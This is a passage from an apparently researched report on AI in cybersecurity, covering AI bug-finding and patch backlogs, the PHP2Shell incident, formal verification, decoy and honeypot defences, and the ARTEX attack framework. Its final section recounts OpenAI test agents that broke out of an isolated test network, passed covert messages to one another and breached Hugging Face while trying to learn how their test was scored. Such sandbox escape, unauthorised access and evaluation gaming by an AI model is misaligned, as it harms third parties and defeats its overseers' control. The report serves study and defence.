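3. The finder reports it privately to the software's maintainers. By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner.
4. The maintainers write a patch and test that it doesn't break other programs.
5. They release a new version, and distributors turn it into packages that administrators can install.
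6. Everyone who runs the software installs the update, often after testing it first.

AI has sped up the first step, finding bugs, the most. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that several partners in Project Glasswing were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. AI also helps confirm bugs and can draft patches, but people usually decide whether a report is right and whether a patch is safe to ship. The last two steps depend on thousands of separate organisations, so giving bug finders a better model does little to speed them up.

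Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw found by Claude Mythos Preview at two weeks. This is probably too optimistic as a forecast, because the average covers only finished repairs and so leaves out the slow ones. At the time, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

### How many flaws the programmes have fixed

The US defence research agency DARPA tested the technical part of this process in a challenge that ended in August 2025. Automated systems searched open-source software for flaws that the organisers had planted. They found 86% of these flaws and patched 68%, at an average cost of about $152 a task. Because the flaws were planted, the organisers could count how many the systems missed. However, the challenge did not require maintainers to accept the patches or users to install them.

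By 22 May 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. People, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had by then disclosed 1,596 flaws of all severities across 281 projects, and 97 of those flaws had patches, according to the company's dashboard as quoted by Openwall (2026).

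About three months later, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger of findings. The total had risen to 26,153, but the ledger listed only 2,736. Of these, 202 were marked as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and 2 as duplicates. Another 2,096 were with maintainers but not confirmed as fixed, and 191 had apparently not gone to them yet. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, which Garrity could not reconcile with the ledger's 202.

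Garrity, of the security data company VulnCheck, calculates that Anthropic's programme has fixed 0.8% of its 26,153 findings. That measure is harsh, because most of the findings are candidates that nobody has checked. Of the roughly 2,500 that reached maintainers, about 8% have been fixed according to the ledger, or 17% according to the dashboard.

Organisations repair flaws much faster when they find them in their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Business customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanner, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says this was faster than open-source repair because the customers were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and private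 disclosure.

OpenAI reports much larger numbers. Its scanning service, Codex Security, covered more than 30,000 codebases between March and June, according to *Daybreak* (2026). Human reviewers marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and software judged over 500,000 to be fixed. The smaller number is better evidence because a person looked at each case. But it still counts findings, which can be minor, and OpenAI doesn't say how many were confirmed vulnerabilities.

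Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for open-source projects, pays security researchers to check findings and patches before maintainers see them. Its first five-day sprint produced hundreds of issues to review and dozens of accepted patches. Google said in October 2025 that its repair agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that people had reviewed each one.

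| Programme | Found or reported | Confirmed | Patched | Installed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DARPA challenge, August 2025 | 86% of planted flaws | Known in advance | 68% of planted flaws | Not tested |
| Glasswing, open source, May 2026 | 23,019 found; 1,596 disclosed | 1,587 of 1,752 checked | 97 | No figure |
| Glasswing, open source, about three months later | 26,153 found; about 2,500 reported | No comparable figure | 202 or 421 | No figure |
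| Firefox 150 | No separate figure | 271 | 271 | No figure |
| Codex Security, June 2026 | No figure | No figure | Over 70,000 findings marked by people; over 500,000 judged by software | No figure |
| Patch the Planet, first sprint | Hundreds of issues | No figure | Dozens | No figure |
| CodeMender, October 2025 | No figure | No figure | 72 | No figure |

The last column, which matters most to an attacker, is empty. A fix for a browser that updates itself may reach most users within days, but a patched library may be part of hundreds of other products, each of which needs its own update.

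### The backlog

Open-source software often depends on very few people. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they lacked capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

Many reports are also wrong. The maintainer of curl, a tool for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos. Three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Garrity also compared severity ratings in the ledger and found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that highly. Overrating even a real flaw does harm, because it delays more urgent work.

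Because of the 245 withdrawals, Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim that over 90% of its findings are correct. The withdrawals are a reason for doubt, but they will be overrepresented among the first reports settled, because withdrawing a report takes minutes while fixing a flaw takes weeks. The outcomes of the 2,096 open reports will be much better evidence.

By the ledger's count, maintainers made about 40 fixes a month in the first five months. At that pace, they would need more than four years to clear those open reports. Using the dashboard's figure, they would need slightly more than two years. The pace may well increase as more reports approach the 90-day limit, but new findings will also arrive.

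Organisations also face a backlog of patches to install. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse tells all organisations to prepare for a rush of updates across everything they run. The NCSC advises them to update internet-facing systems first and to automate updates where they can. They may have to retire some old technology if nobody can secure it.

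Attackers were already exploiting flaws faster than organisations fixed them before the new models arrived. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of their critical flaws that were under known attack. The median time before mass exploitation of such flaws was detected on the internet was five days. Verizon's 2025 report found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as VPN gateways, and took a median of 32 days to do so. Defenders could gain far more by shortening the 55 days than an attack agent would by shortening the five.

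### When a patch helps attackers

Publishing a patch also lets attackers learn where the flaw was by studying what changed, and every machine without the update still has that flaw. Finding a flaw from its patch used to take skill and time, but GLM-5.3 built its cheap browser exploits from published patches.

Open-source projects can hardly keep patches secret, because their code is public. But they can prepare a repair privately, then publish the code, packages and warning together, so that attackers and administrators learn of the flaw at the same time. This works only if everyone involved keeps the flaw secret until then.

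### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP, a programming language, runs on about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell. Under certain conditions, the flaws let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how a developer saw the first signs of the worse flaw in 2024, while repairing something that outside auditors had reported. The security team suspected that an attack was possible but found no way to carry it out. It considered several repairs, but each would have broken existing programs, created new ways to overload servers or forced changes to many outside extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled for months, in what the foundation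 calls a "structural failure".

AI-aided research ended the delay. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP under Patch the Planet on 30 July and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and OpenAI and another firm, Wiz, later found further ways to exploit it. The lack of a known way to exploit a flaw is now a poor reason to postpone its repair, because an attacker with a similar model might have made the same discovery.

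Even at top priority, the repair took another ten weeks. PHP's security team was also handling other reports. From the start of July to mid-October, it published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps to sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

The team had planned the release for 22 October. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online, so PHP brought the release forward by a day. The patches came out at 13:40 UTC on 21 October, nearly 23 hours after the leak, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). Many administrators then relied on packages prepared by a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, who said some administrators lacked the skills to prepare their own.

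On the day of the release, some websites were in maintenance mode, probably as a precaution, according to reports collected in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). Administrators without a patch had few alternatives. Tsai also quotes a PHP developer who said that only updating would help. Temporary changes to settings and filters lowered the risk, but somebody got past the internet company Cloudflare's filters for this flaw after it invited people to try.

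*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, three days before the public leak. If that is right, someone outside the small group that knew about the flaws had learned of them early or found them independently. The security firm OffSeq runs honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks. They received their first suspicious request about 16 hours before the patch, and nine network addresses had made attempts within 48 hours (OffSeq, *PHP2Shell in the wild*, 2026). These honeypots can't be broken into, so they show only who attempted an attack.

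Attempts to break in multiplied after the patches came out, but few succeeded at first. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported confirmed exploitation in late October, but not the mass attacks that had been feared. Deniz (2026), in *php2shell*, reports that a professional tester in a public contest took about 19 hours to break into an unpatched server that held $2,000 in Bitcoin as bait, and then published a demonstration exploit.

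Serious damage came a week after the patches. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that a suspected China-linked attacker used AI to help build an attack exploiting the flaws and took full control of 25 servers. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) reports 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries. The reports describe AI assistance, which is not enough to call the attack autonomous.

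On 19 November, after the October patches, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, including an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days later, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, described a flaw that made the same kind of attack possible again. Site owners who had rushed to update in October had to update again.

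Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concluded that defenders had largely averted mass hacking. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted in what some called "Black October". Nobody can say how much fast updating limited the hacking and how much the difficulty of the exploit did. Closing a site for a day still seems a reasonable decision for an owner who knew of a leak and had no patch. Deniz's team updated over 300 sites within 24 hours, largely because it already had a list of which servers ran which version, though Deniz's account also promotes the tool that kept the list. Sites on PHP 8.1 or older were harder to protect, because the PHP project no longer regularly supports those versions and supplied only limited repairs for some of them.

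### Writing software with fewer flaws

Fixing a flaw takes the least work when it is caught in a proposed code change, because a flaw that never reaches users needs no disclosure, patch or installation. OpenAI's Codex Security can review each recent change, including code that an AI wrote, and suggest a correction before release. This fits into developers' existing work. The review is less reassuring when the same model wrote the code, since the model may overlook the same mistake twice.

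Both PHP flaws were memory errors, in which a program uses a part of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. PHP's core is written in C, in which programmers have to manage much of the memory themselves. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors automatically. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, mainly because its developers wrote more of their new code in such languages. This is encouraging for projects that can't rewrite all their existing code.

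Memory-safe languages don't prevent logic bugs, in which the program runs smoothly but breaks one of its own rules, for example by showing one customer another's records. Automated tests often miss these because nothing crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best.

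### Proving that code is safe

Testing can find flaws in a program but cannot show that it has none. Formal verification can show this, within limits. An expert models the machine the program runs on and writes a specification that states exactly what the program must or must not do. A person or an AI then writes a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification for every permitted input, and a small, trusted program checks each step. If an AI makes a mistake in the proof, it does no harm because the checker rejects it.

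Nearly all software used to take too much work to verify formally. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), the company and its partner Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks.

The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned each test into a specification that the compiled program must exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing every such input is impossible because their number has more than 150 million digits, but a proof covers them all. Claude's proofs run to about 180 million lines, and the work uncovered hundreds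 of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

What the proofs cover is narrower than "123 secure libraries". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the conditions:

- They apply to 239 entry points, the places where a test calls into a library. Code that no test reaches stays unproved.
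- They assume a single-threaded program (one that does one thing at a time), a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux.
- They concern versions compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor found in few ordinary servers or laptops.
- They say nothing about other bugs. A library that accepts a forged certificate without crashing would pass.

In some cases Claude patched the code and then produced a proof for the patched version. Users get the proof's guarantee only if the maintainers accept the patch and the users install it, so a proven patch can face the same delays as any other repair.

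Later work has removed some of these limits for single programs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for one complete program on x86, the type of processor in most servers. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs that go beyond ruling out crashes. AI agents proved that the core library of the messaging app Signal has important security properties, such as protecting past messages if an attacker later steals a key. The proofs apply to the library's unmodified code as compiled for ARM processors, the type in most phones.

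The Signal work comprises about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of unproved specifications and processor description. If the unproved lines are wrong, the software can be insecure even when the proof is valid. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck now that AI can produce proofs easily. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but the PHP case supports their argument. A proof would have ruled out the worse PHP flaw only if the model it relied on had covered what happens when a request runs out of memory.

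For now, the best candidates for proof are small components that many programs share and that handle data from untrusted sources, such as libraries for reading images or encrypting messages. Proving one such component correct protects many products, and experts can state fairly exactly what its code should do. It is much harder to specify everything that a hospital's patient system must never do, and a proof about that system's code would not rule out a default password left unchanged.

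## Protecting networks and detecting autonomous intruders

A fully patched network can still contain a default password or a forgotten access key, and an attacking agent will look for both. In November 2026 the NCSC claimed that agents exploit familiar weaknesses faster, which implies that familiar protections should still work. Martin quotes the agency as saying that the agents' tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". But agents search so thoroughly that a network owner can no longer rely on an attacker overlooking a weakness.

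The attack framework that most worried the NCSC was ARTEX, an open-source system in which several agents work on an attack together. Its author released it in July 2026. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports that criminals and spies were using it by late August, in some cases gaining privileged access within hours of choosing a target. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that used it to speed up work they already did, such as scanning networks, attacking logins and exploiting web applications. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reports that one of these groups, Storm-3358, turned to the financial sector in October. ARTEX's author withdrew it that month, but people who had already downloaded it still have their copies.

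### How ordinary measures slow an agent

The 2017 theft from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, helps show where each measure applies. *Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) divides the attack into three stages. The attackers broke into public web servers through a known flaw, found an unencrypted file of database logins there, and used the logins to copy an estimated 143 million records. People carried out this attack, but an AI agent would have to go through much the same stages.

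The first measure is to take systems off the public internet, because an agent can't attack a service it can't reach. The NCSC's December post advises organisations to reduce what they expose and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* includes both in its five urgent steps. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, the NCSC's Paul Chichester also recommends dealing with old systems and strengthening identity and access controls. Some systems have to stay public, as Equifax's website did, but most organisations also expose services that only their own staff need.

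Strong sign-in, for example with a hardware key, makes a stolen password useless on its own, but it does not protect the secrets that programs use to sign in to other programs. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers have used ARTEX to search the code-sharing site GitHub for such secrets. The secrets belonged to applications that act inside an organisation's systems through OAuth, a standard that lets an application work without a user's password. Agents then used those applications to act inside the organisations.

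Short-lived credentials are a partial defence against credential theft. If a secret expires after an hour, an agent that finds it in last year's code cannot use it. But an agent already on the machine can use a fresh one within seconds, or request the next one as the legitimate program does.

Least privilege means giving each account only the access its work requires. If the logins on Equifax's web servers had allowed only single customer lookups, the thieves would have had to make millions of separate requests, which somebody might have noticed. Separating networks puts barriers between parts of an organisation that don't need to communicate, so an intruder needs another flaw or login to cross each one. This delays a very capable agent but may not stop it. Zero Energy had separate domains, and the Astra models still got through.

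If other measures fail, a ransomware victim that can restore its data from a backup doesn't have to pay to get it back. An organisation needs a backup that no administrator account on the main network can delete. It also needs to practise restoring from it, because many organisations discover only in an emergency that a backup is incomplete. Backups don't help against data theft, which is what happened at Equifax.

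According to the NCSC, good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen. Against the strongest models, however, hardening helps mainly by forcing an intruder to take more steps, each of which may trigger an alarm. If every step has an independent chance *p* of exposing the intruder, the chance of completing *n* steps unnoticed is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. With *p* at 5%, an intruder stays hidden through 10 steps about 60% of the time, but through 40 steps only about 13% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, because an agent that finds a blind spot can keep using it, so the benefit of extra steps is probably smaller.

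### From log entries to an alarm

Detecting an intruder usually involves these steps:

1. Sensors record events such as sign-ins, programs starting, files opening and network connections.
2. A central system collects the records and links those that concern the same account or machine.
3. Software compares them with traces of earlier attacks and with normal behaviour.
4. The software raises alerts and ranks them by urgency.
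5. An analyst looks for an innocent explanation.
6. If there isn't one, somebody contains the intruder.

On Zero Energy nobody was doing the last two, so even a perfect alert would have achieved nothing.

The older detection method is to look for known traces, such as a network address that an attacker used before or a file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Matching is fast and causes few false alarms, but changing a single byte of a file changes its hash. An agent that writes a new tool for each victim leaves no known hash to match, and both the Astra models and GLM-5.3 wrote their own tools in tests. Attackers want help avoiding detection. Of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 64.7% used Claude to disguise files or code, and 54.9% used it to weaken a victim's defences. The figures don't measure how often these users escaped detection.

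Behavioural detection looks for actions an intruder has to take, whatever tools it uses. For example, an account meant for nightly backups might sign in from a web server, list every user, search folders for passwords and try them on twenty machines, all within two minutes. Each action might be innocent, but the sequence is very suspicious. An agent can rewrite its tools and change the order of some steps, but to spread through a network it still has to find other machines and a way into them.

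Speed is another clue, since GTG-1002 made several requests per second at its peak. But companies' own scripts and AI agents also work that fast, and an attacking agent could wait between steps. Detection software therefore has to learn what is normal for each account. It also has to raise very few false alarms. If a company records 10 million events a day and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000, analysts get 1,000 false alerts a day. Requiring several suspicious events in sequence before alerting analysts reduces that number but delays the alarm.

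If stealthier agents replace today's noisy ones, they will have to work more slowly, which at least gives defenders more time.

### What the standard catalogue leaves out

Many security products label their alerts with ID numbers from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, so that companies can tell whether they have seen the same technique. Guru and colleagues could match every action they observed to an existing entry, but they found no entry for the orchestration that distinguished GTG-1002.

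Existing alerts are still useful despite this gap, because using a stolen login has the same technique number whether a human or an AI agent tries it. But an analyst who sees only a list of techniques can't tell whether the intruder is a patient human or an agent that may reach the next machine in minutes.

Anthropic is discussing changes to the catalogue with MITRE. Adding an entry may be difficult because Anthropic could read the conversations in which Claude planned its next move, while a victim sees only the results. A useful entry would have to describe something that appears in the victim's records, such as an attacker changing approach unusually quickly after each failure.

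Defenders can set up services that make an agent reveal more about itself. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes fake services that hand over fake credentials only after the visitor completes a task, such as writing a short record explaining a change to the system. Models word such texts differently. The researchers identified the right model out of 15 candidates about 90% of the time, and the right scaffolding out of four in 92% of runs. When they told agents to give a false name, the agents' statements about their identity became useless, but their writing still helped identify them.

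The March 2026 report on HACCAs had found it unclear whether agents leave traces that defenders can use to recognise them. These results suggest that they do, at least when the model is already on the defender's list. A newly released or heavily modified model would be harder to identify.

### Experiments with decoys

A decoy server, or honeypot, has no legitimate users, so almost anyone who connects to it is an intruder. This avoids most of the false alarms that other kinds of detection produce. Defenders can also plant fake passwords on real machines and watch for anyone trying to use them.

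Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, looked for AI attackers on the open internet by running deliberately vulnerable decoy servers at ten addresses for about three months. The servers' messages contained hidden instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary attack program would ignore. If a visitor followed them, a typical reply time of under about two seconds suggested that it wasn't a person. The servers recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts, of which eight, about one in a million, possibly came from AI agents.

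They had calibrated both tests on agents running GPT-4o, a 2024 model. One of the two sessions they describe in detail had gaps of more than ten seconds between commands and probably involved a person. The count also leaves out any agent that ignored the hidden instructions, and Pasquini and colleagues point out that developers increasingly train newer models to ignore them. The count is therefore a poor guide to how common autonomous intruders are now, and the same method would probably miss many of them.

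Singer and colleagues studied decoys inside company networks. They used their software, Perry, to build realistic test networks and run 55 combinations of attacker and defence. Attackers based on language models available by mid-2025 wasted 88–92% of their commands on decoy machines, though an attacker can still do harm with the rest. One layered set of decoys delayed attackers by 3% to 49%, depending on their strategy, so a defender who tests against a single attacker could badly misjudge the benefit. In another case, deliberately leaking a false map of the network made an attack take 3.2 times as long.

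In November 2026, Roh and colleagues described a defence that moves attackers from the real system to an isolated copy. Before any attack, Claude Opus 4.8 read a web application's source code, predicted where an attacker would probe, and planned decoy pages and fake passwords. During the attack, a simple program watched each visitor. Anyone who used a fake password, opened a decoy page or attacked one of the predicted weak spots was then confined to the copy.

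| Attacker | Test | Real application compromised without the defence | With the defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 web flaws, also used to develop the defence | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | The same 40 flaws | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20 new flaws | 15 | 0 |

The defence typically recognised ARTEX after five or six requests, in less than 30 seconds. Many of ARTEX's exploits still worked, but only on the copy. Planning took 7 to 16 minutes and cost a little over $2 per application, so even a small organisation could use the defence if it had the source code and someone to run the system.

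The zero success rates don't prove that the defence gives complete protection. ARTEX had solved 30 tasks without the defence that also had a valid run with it. It solved none of them with the defence, but a true success rate of up to 11.6% would be consistent with that result. Roh and colleagues ran each task only once per set-up. They also didn't test blocking the same visitors, which might have protected the real application just as well.

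Real websites would be harder to protect than the test set-up. The researchers gave each attacker its own connection, so the system could always match requests to their sender, but a real attacker could change address and be treated as a new visitor. In 117 runs, the system never sent a simulated ordinary visitor to the copy, but that visitor only followed links and didn't log in, search or upload anything. A customer mistaken for an attacker would have stayed in the copy, because the system never moved anyone back.

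Stronger models would probably do better against this defence. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret as real in 80 runs, while ARTEX reported one as real in 30 of 120 tasks, though differences in the two attackers' scaffolding and instructions may explain part of the gap. In 17 of 39 plans, the defence failed to predict which part of the application was vulnerable, so it depended on the attacker probing elsewhere first. A better attacker might need fewer attempts. The experiments did not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Mythos 5.2.

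Attackers can also tell their agents which clues reveal a decoy. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an agent given specific clues correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time, compared with 19% without them. *Honeyval* (2026), a framework for testing decoy websites run by language models, accounts for this by letting attacking agents report a suspected decoy and leave. Decoys will probably remain useful as alarms for longer than as traps, because an intruder that tries a planted password reveals its presence even if it then recognises the decoy.

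### Defensive agents and the cost of a mistake

Defenders could also use agents to watch the network and contain intruders. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that defenders can't yet use agents as freely as attackers do. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* starts from a researcher's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so an attacker's agent can try something, check the result and try again. Defenders have no such test, because a quiet network may still contain an intruder nobody has noticed.

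Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker whose attempt fails usually loses only some time, but a defensive action changes a system that people are using. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports Chismon's examples of a patch that takes down the VPN and a firewall rule that breaks a business function. In a hospital, a similar mistake could cut doctors off from patients' records, and in a factory it could stop production. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and be accountable for it.

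The NCSC suggests judging whether to automate an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table illustrates how these criteria might apply to some common actions.

| Action | If it is a mistake | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising threat reports | An analyst loses time or misses a detail | Software can do this now |
| Quarantining a file that matches known malware | One user can't open a file | Antivirus software, automatically |
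| Isolating one office laptop or locking one ordinary account | One person can't work for a while | Some products, automatically, if the owner allows it |
| Changing a firewall rule for the whole company | A business function may stop | A person |
| Disconnecting a patient-record server or factory controls | Care or production may stop | A person who knows what depends on the system |

Most of the safer uses of AI produce advice. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, lists hardening systems and improving threat detection among the ways AI could help. *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) describes an agent system, sold by Microsoft, that turns an article about a threat such as ARTEX into checks for exposed systems, detection rules and a ranked list of fixes. This is the seller's own description, but a poor suggestion does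 little damage if a person reviews it before changing anything.

The British government is planning Cyber Shield, a defence for government networks and critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly reports that "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against them, possibly without human intervention. The blue agents would detect and contain break-ins at machine speed, according to Futurescot. Chismon acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough, and the NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on the problem. He advises organisations to keep improving their security "the traditional way" rather than wait for such systems.

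A defensive agent also gives attackers something new to exploit. It has to read logs and files that may contain text written by the intruder, including hidden instructions like those Reworr and Volkov used against attackers. It also needs wide permissions to contain a break-in, so an intruder could gain a lot by misleading it. Even without taking it over, an intruder might provoke it into locking out the staff who could help.

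Requiring approval is safer but takes time, and someone has to be available to give it. Even GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed many hours for Zero Energy, so a half-hour wait for approval is acceptable if the alert comes early. An organisation with nine-to-five security staff leaves its network unattended for 16 hours overnight and 64 hours over a weekend. It could let software isolate ordinary laptops at night and keep a person on call to approve anything that might interrupt care or production.

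## Responding to an attack in progress

Software can isolate a laptop in seconds, but stopping a whole attack usually takes several organisations, because only a model provider or a cloud company may be able to shut down the attacker whose damage the victim sees. The best documented example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test, and both companies and a team of outside researchers have published detailed accounts.

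### Who can do what

A response has roughly seven steps, which often overlap.

| Step | Who can do it | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice the attack | Victim, sometimes the model provider | Each sees only part of it |
| Contain it | Victim; cloud company for rented machines | Containment can interrupt the victim's own services |
| Preserve evidence | Everyone who holds logs | Rebuilding a machine destroys what was on it |
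| Identify the model and its operator | Model provider, cloud company, police | The victim's logs show commands, not the model behind them |
| Cut off accounts or computing | Model provider or cloud company, sometimes on a court's order | An attacker with its own machines needs neither company |
| Notify others | Victim, model provider, authorities | Other victims may still be unknown |
| Recover | Victim | Stolen logins work until somebody replaces them |

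A model provider's ban doesn't remove the access an intruder already has to the victim's systems, as the GTG-1002 case showed, so the victim has to close that access itself. The victim may also need help to identify the attacker. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), three days after the attack ended, it still didn't know which model it had faced.

### What OpenAI's agents did

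OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that apply to customers, and it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. They could install software only through Artifactory, a JFrog package store that OpenAI ran on its own network.

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks began leaving each other messages in Artifactory, then exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research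 model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a smaller role.

The agents first took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone. According to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, they never broke out of that customer's container into Modal's platform. From there they exploited flaws in how Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They copied private test data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

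Hugging Face believed the agents had come to steal test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many agents had already worked out the expected answers but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

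The agents were careful in some respects. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee told Fortune the agents made every destructive request to the cloud system in a mode that only simulates the result. A ransomware gang's agents would have had no reason to take such precautions, so the limited damage is weak evidence of what such access could lead to.

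### The dates

OpenAI's technical report dates the first leak of secrets from Hugging Face's servers to 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. The last recorded action came about 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday 13 July. Press reports often give the attack's length as four and a half days, counting from 9 July, when the agents were still setting up their base outside Hugging Face.

| Date (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
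| 27 June | OpenAI investigates an alert and lets the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of Artifactory |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Last recorded action at Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
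| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops training the internal model |

### How each company noticed

At Hugging Face, an AI system that sorts security alerts connected several signals and recognised a break-in. But it rated the danger too low to call the staff on duty, which delayed the response, according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026). Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that the company's defences had blocked many related attempts over several days, but nobody had followed them up. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so staff probably took up the case on the Monday, after the agents had had all weekend to operate.

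Staff seem to have acted within hours of becoming involved. They shut down the part of the dataset system that the agents were exploiting and cut off internal network access. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* places the last recorded action after access was cut off. The attack had already slowed by then, from 7,677 actions on Saturday to 3,892 on Sunday. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs had ended early on Sunday, for reasons they couldn't establish, so the defenders' actions don't explain the whole decline.

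OpenAI had more warning but made less use of it. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning, and responders traced it to agents using Artifactory to communicate and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

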